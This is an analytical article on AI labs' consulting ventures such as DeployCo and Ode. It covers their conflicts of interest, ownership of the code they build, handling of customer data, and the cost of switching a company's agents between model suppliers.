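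It can be hard to tell whether the extra use is worth paying for. BBVA at first wanted only to automate writing its credit documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*, an interview with DeployCo's Arnaud Fournier. OpenAI suggested assessing credit risk continuously, which turned a yearly task into a weekly or daily one. If each assessment needs the same amount of computing, weekly assessments use 52 times as much as yearly ones. The suggestion was good for OpenAI's sales, but it may also have been excellent advice, since a bank that learns early about a borrower's trouble can lose less money.

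Fournier said that part of the team's job is to explain that customers don't need the heaviest use of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's top model, for every task. OpenAI has a reason to give this advice, because customers who can't afford their bills may abandon their projects. But the advice only helps customers choose among OpenAI's own models.

The conflict is weaker at Ode. Anthropic keeps the revenue from Claude, but Ode's other owners depend more on Ode's fees, and those that also own a customer want to keep that customer's costs low. Payment by results would weaken the conflict further, because a client's spending on Claude reduces the profit that Ode's bonus depends on, but few of Ode's clients pay this way so far.

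### The critics and what they sell

IBM argued in May that companies should not rely on one model. According to Constellation Research's *LLM giants just love private equity partnerships* (2026), IBM expects companies to need a mix of general, specialised and custom models, connected to their own data. It also said that pressure to deliver returns was pushing private equity firms towards joint ventures with the labs. A portfolio company could therefore end up using a model because its owner made a deal with a lab, without anyone comparing it with the alternatives.

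IBM sells software and consulting for running such a mix. Constellation Research agreed with IBM's argument but noted that IBM wanted to reach the same portfolio companies. An owner that stays out of the ventures can still favor one lab. Thoma Bravo turned down both, but in April it made a deal with Google Cloud that gives its companies easier access to Google's Gemini models.

Parekh reported in August that Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, was warning CEOs that the labs were taking their data and intellectual property and would eventually compete with them. Karp offers Palantir as protection, with its software between the customer and the models and its engineers on site. A customer that accepts can change models more easily but then depends on Palantir.

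Karp has a point about competition, since DeployCo already competes with consultancies that use OpenAI's models. When The Decoder asked whether OpenAI could drive out developers who build products on its models, Fournier said there had never been a better time to build but did not directly address the conflict.

### The case for one supplier

OpenAI's main reply is that engineers close to the lab can build for upcoming models and tell its researchers what the current ones do badly. Fournier credited this kind of feedback with sharply improving BBVA's tool between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5. Some of that improvement therefore came from a better model, which other customers could use without hiring DeployCo. BBVA had the advantage of being able to influence which weaknesses OpenAI fixed.

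A single supplier also has fewer excuses when something goes wrong. If a consultancy builds an agent on a lab's model and the agent pays the wrong person, the consultancy and the lab can blame each other. OpenAI promised customers "a unified experience" whether they work with the lab, DeployCo or both.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers who use its agentic features are responsible for supervising them and for the actions those features take. A DeployCo contract could be more generous, for example by promising to pay for mistakes, but no DeployCo contract is public. Ode's customers deal with two separate companies, because Ode builds the system and Anthropic supplies Claude.

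Independent advisers have commercial ties too, such as the big consultancies' partnerships with the labs and Trace3's link to Ode through Apollo. But a consultancy that works with several labs can recommend any of them and still get paid, while OpenAI, DeployCo's majority owner, loses a sale if DeployCo recommends Claude.

### Which models the ventures install

Ode can install rivals' models where Anthropic's do not fit, but it is unclear whether that includes jobs another model could do as well as Claude for less money.

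DeployCo apparently installs only OpenAI's models. The Decoder article *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* reports that every system DeployCo builds ultimately runs on them. OpenAI's launch announcement mentions connecting only OpenAI's models to customers' data, though it does not rule out others. A customer that also wants other labs' models would need to put that in the contract.

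No client of the four acquired firms appears to have said publicly that it had to give up a rival's model. The risk of having to do so is greatest for clients of Fractional AI, a former OpenAI partner. It is not public how many of them have systems that run on OpenAI's models or whether Ode still maintains those systems. Even if no one orders a switch, Ode's engineers have less reason than before to keep up with OpenAI's new releases.

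### Who owns the code

Ode's clients generally own the software it builds for them. DeployCo's project contracts are not public, and OpenAI's general terms settle only part of the question:

- Under OpenAI's services agreement, customers keep the rights to what they put into its models and own what comes out.
- Some OpenAI services include software that customers install on their own systems. They may not modify it or pass it on, may use it only with OpenAI's services, and must delete it when the agreement ends. Open-source components can come with broader rights.

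Neither rule clearly covers custom code that a visiting engineer writes. Even if a customer owns all of that code, its system could stop working when the customer leaves OpenAI, because the code relies on software the customer has to delete. Before work starts, the customer should ask for a list of which parts it will own and which it will only license.

### Confidential information

Axios listed intellectual property and security among the concerns that could slow companies' use of AI. Deployment engineers add to these concerns because they see both the data a business sends to a model and how the business works.

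Fournier told The Decoder that OpenAI does not train its models on customers' data unless a customer explicitly asks it to. The few exceptions are research partnerships that go through extensive regulatory review. OpenAI's data processing addendum, in effect since January 2026, also limits the company to processing customers' data on their instructions. OpenAI enters into the addendum on behalf of its affiliates too, and these would normally include a company it controls, such as DeployCo. If OpenAI keeps to these terms, Karp's accusation is wrong about training.

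OpenAI has stricter published rules for its subcontractors. Its *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, bar them from moving a customer's data out of systems the customer manages without the customer's written approval. Subcontractors must report a security incident to OpenAI within 24 hours, but may not tell the customer unless OpenAI directs them to or the law requires it. A customer should therefore set a deadline for OpenAI to notify it of incidents. The rules do not mention DeployCo, so they might not apply to DeployCo's own engineers.

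Anthropic's data storage policy affects customers whether or not they hire Ode. In August, Parekh reported that Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they used its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch attacks spread over several requests, and admitted that the policy would be unpopular. OpenAI was previewing a system to detect such attacks without keeping the data. A company that cannot let a supplier store its data would have had good reason to choose OpenAI or a less capable Claude model.

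Know-how is harder to protect than files. OpenAI wrote that DeployCo would "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take those lessons to more organisations. Suppose a retailer shows DeployCo's engineers an unusually good method for predicting which goods customers will return. The engineers could leave every file behind and still build something similar for a competitor. The retailer would also benefit from what the engineers had learned elsewhere, so the exchange could help a company with ordinary methods but hurt one whose methods are its main advantage.

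OpenAI's staffing rules bar subcontractors' staff on its projects from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written consent. The rules do not stop them from working for a customer's competitor, though a customer can ask OpenAI to pass on the customer's own policy.

Another problem is that the investors own companies that compete with the ventures' customers. Ode, for example, works for Citrin Cooperman, an accounting firm that Blackstone owns, and for Baker Tilly, another accounting firm. Goldman Sachs has a stake in both ventures. Neither venture appears to have published rules on what investors may learn about customers. Directors of a services firm usually see information about large contracts, not clients' files, but even the purpose of a project could be useful to a competitor's owner. A customer can ask for a clause that keeps project information from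 investors, and for engineers who do not also work for its competitors.

### What it takes to replace a model

A hypothetical building-supplies distributor has an agent that answers questions about late orders. The agent reads the order records, checks the delivery company's tracking data and can refund up to $200. The distributor wants to replace the agent's OpenAI model with Claude.

| Part of the system | What the distributor has to do |
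|---|---|
| Order and customer records | Keep them |
| Connectors to the records | Keep them if they use an open standard, but retest what the agent can see and do |
| Link to the model | Keep most of it and add a gateway that translates between suppliers' formats |
| Written instructions | Rewrite some, because models can respond differently to the same words |
| Software that controls the agent's steps | Adjust or rebuild it |
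| OpenAI's licensed software | Delete and replace it |
| Any specially trained version of the old model | Train the new model or do without |
| The $200 limit | Keep it if ordinary software enforces it, and retest it either way |
| Past cases with known answers | Keep them and run them all again |
| Security and privacy review | Repeat it for the new supplier |

Connecting models to other software is the easier part of avoiding reliance on one lab. For example, LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* describes a gateway that lets Anthropic's coding tool run on OpenAI's models. Anthropic also builds its connectors on MCP, an open standard for linking AI to other software. But the two leaders of Anthropic's developer platform argue in Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* that the software controlling an agent should suit one family of models. This advice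 serves Anthropic's interests, but a system that works adequately with every model may well be less reliable than one built around a single family.

Testing can reveal problems that don't show up in an average score. Suppose the old agent handled 480 of 500 past cases correctly and the new one handles 485. The new agent could have fixed 13 of the old errors and made 8 new ones. If one of the new errors is a refund to the wrong customer, the distributor has more work to do despite the better score.

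If switching takes two engineers two months, it costs about $133,000, using Activant's figure of $400,000 a year per engineer. A distributor that spends $300,000 a year on the old model and can save 40% by switching would recover that cost in 13 months. One that spends $30,000 would need 11 years, so it is in practice locked in even if its contract lets it leave at any time. Companies would have to do some of this work even if they stayed, because they also have to retest their agents when their existing lab replaces a model.

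Switching is a much bigger problem for a company with many connected systems. Activant Capital contrasted a program that a customer can drop at renewal with a system that engineers have spent eighteen months building into its main operations. Switching twenty agents like the distributor's would cost about $2.7 million, not counting the connections between them. Activant recommends paying more at the start for a design that lets the customer change models, though as a venture capital firm it could profit from start-ups that sell such designs. The extra cost makes sense for a company with a large model bill or a real chance of switching, but not for every small project.

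*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), written by the founder of an AI company, compares the labs' tools with PL/SQL, a programming language that Oracle added to its databases. Companies could move ordinary database queries to another supplier, but they spent decades writing business rules in PL/SQL, which ran only on Oracle's databases, and leaving meant rewriting those rules. AI coding tools should make such a rewrite cheap now, but a company cannot use them to find out which undocumented rules its old system followed.

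### How many companies use several models

The share of enterprises running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%, according to a chart published with Messer's October article. These companies evidently have the contracts and some of the skills to work with more than one supplier, but the figure does not show how easily they could move a particular system to another supplier. A company might use Claude to write software, an OpenAI model to answer customers and Gemini in its office programs, and have no replacement ready for any of them.

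Companies as small as Ode's intended clients may have less experience comparing models, but a basic comparison need not cost much. At 10 cents a case, running 500 past cases through three models costs $150, plus the time to prepare the cases and check the answers. A customer can ask DeployCo or Ode to run this comparison before choosing a model, and have its own staff mark the results without knowing which model produced them.
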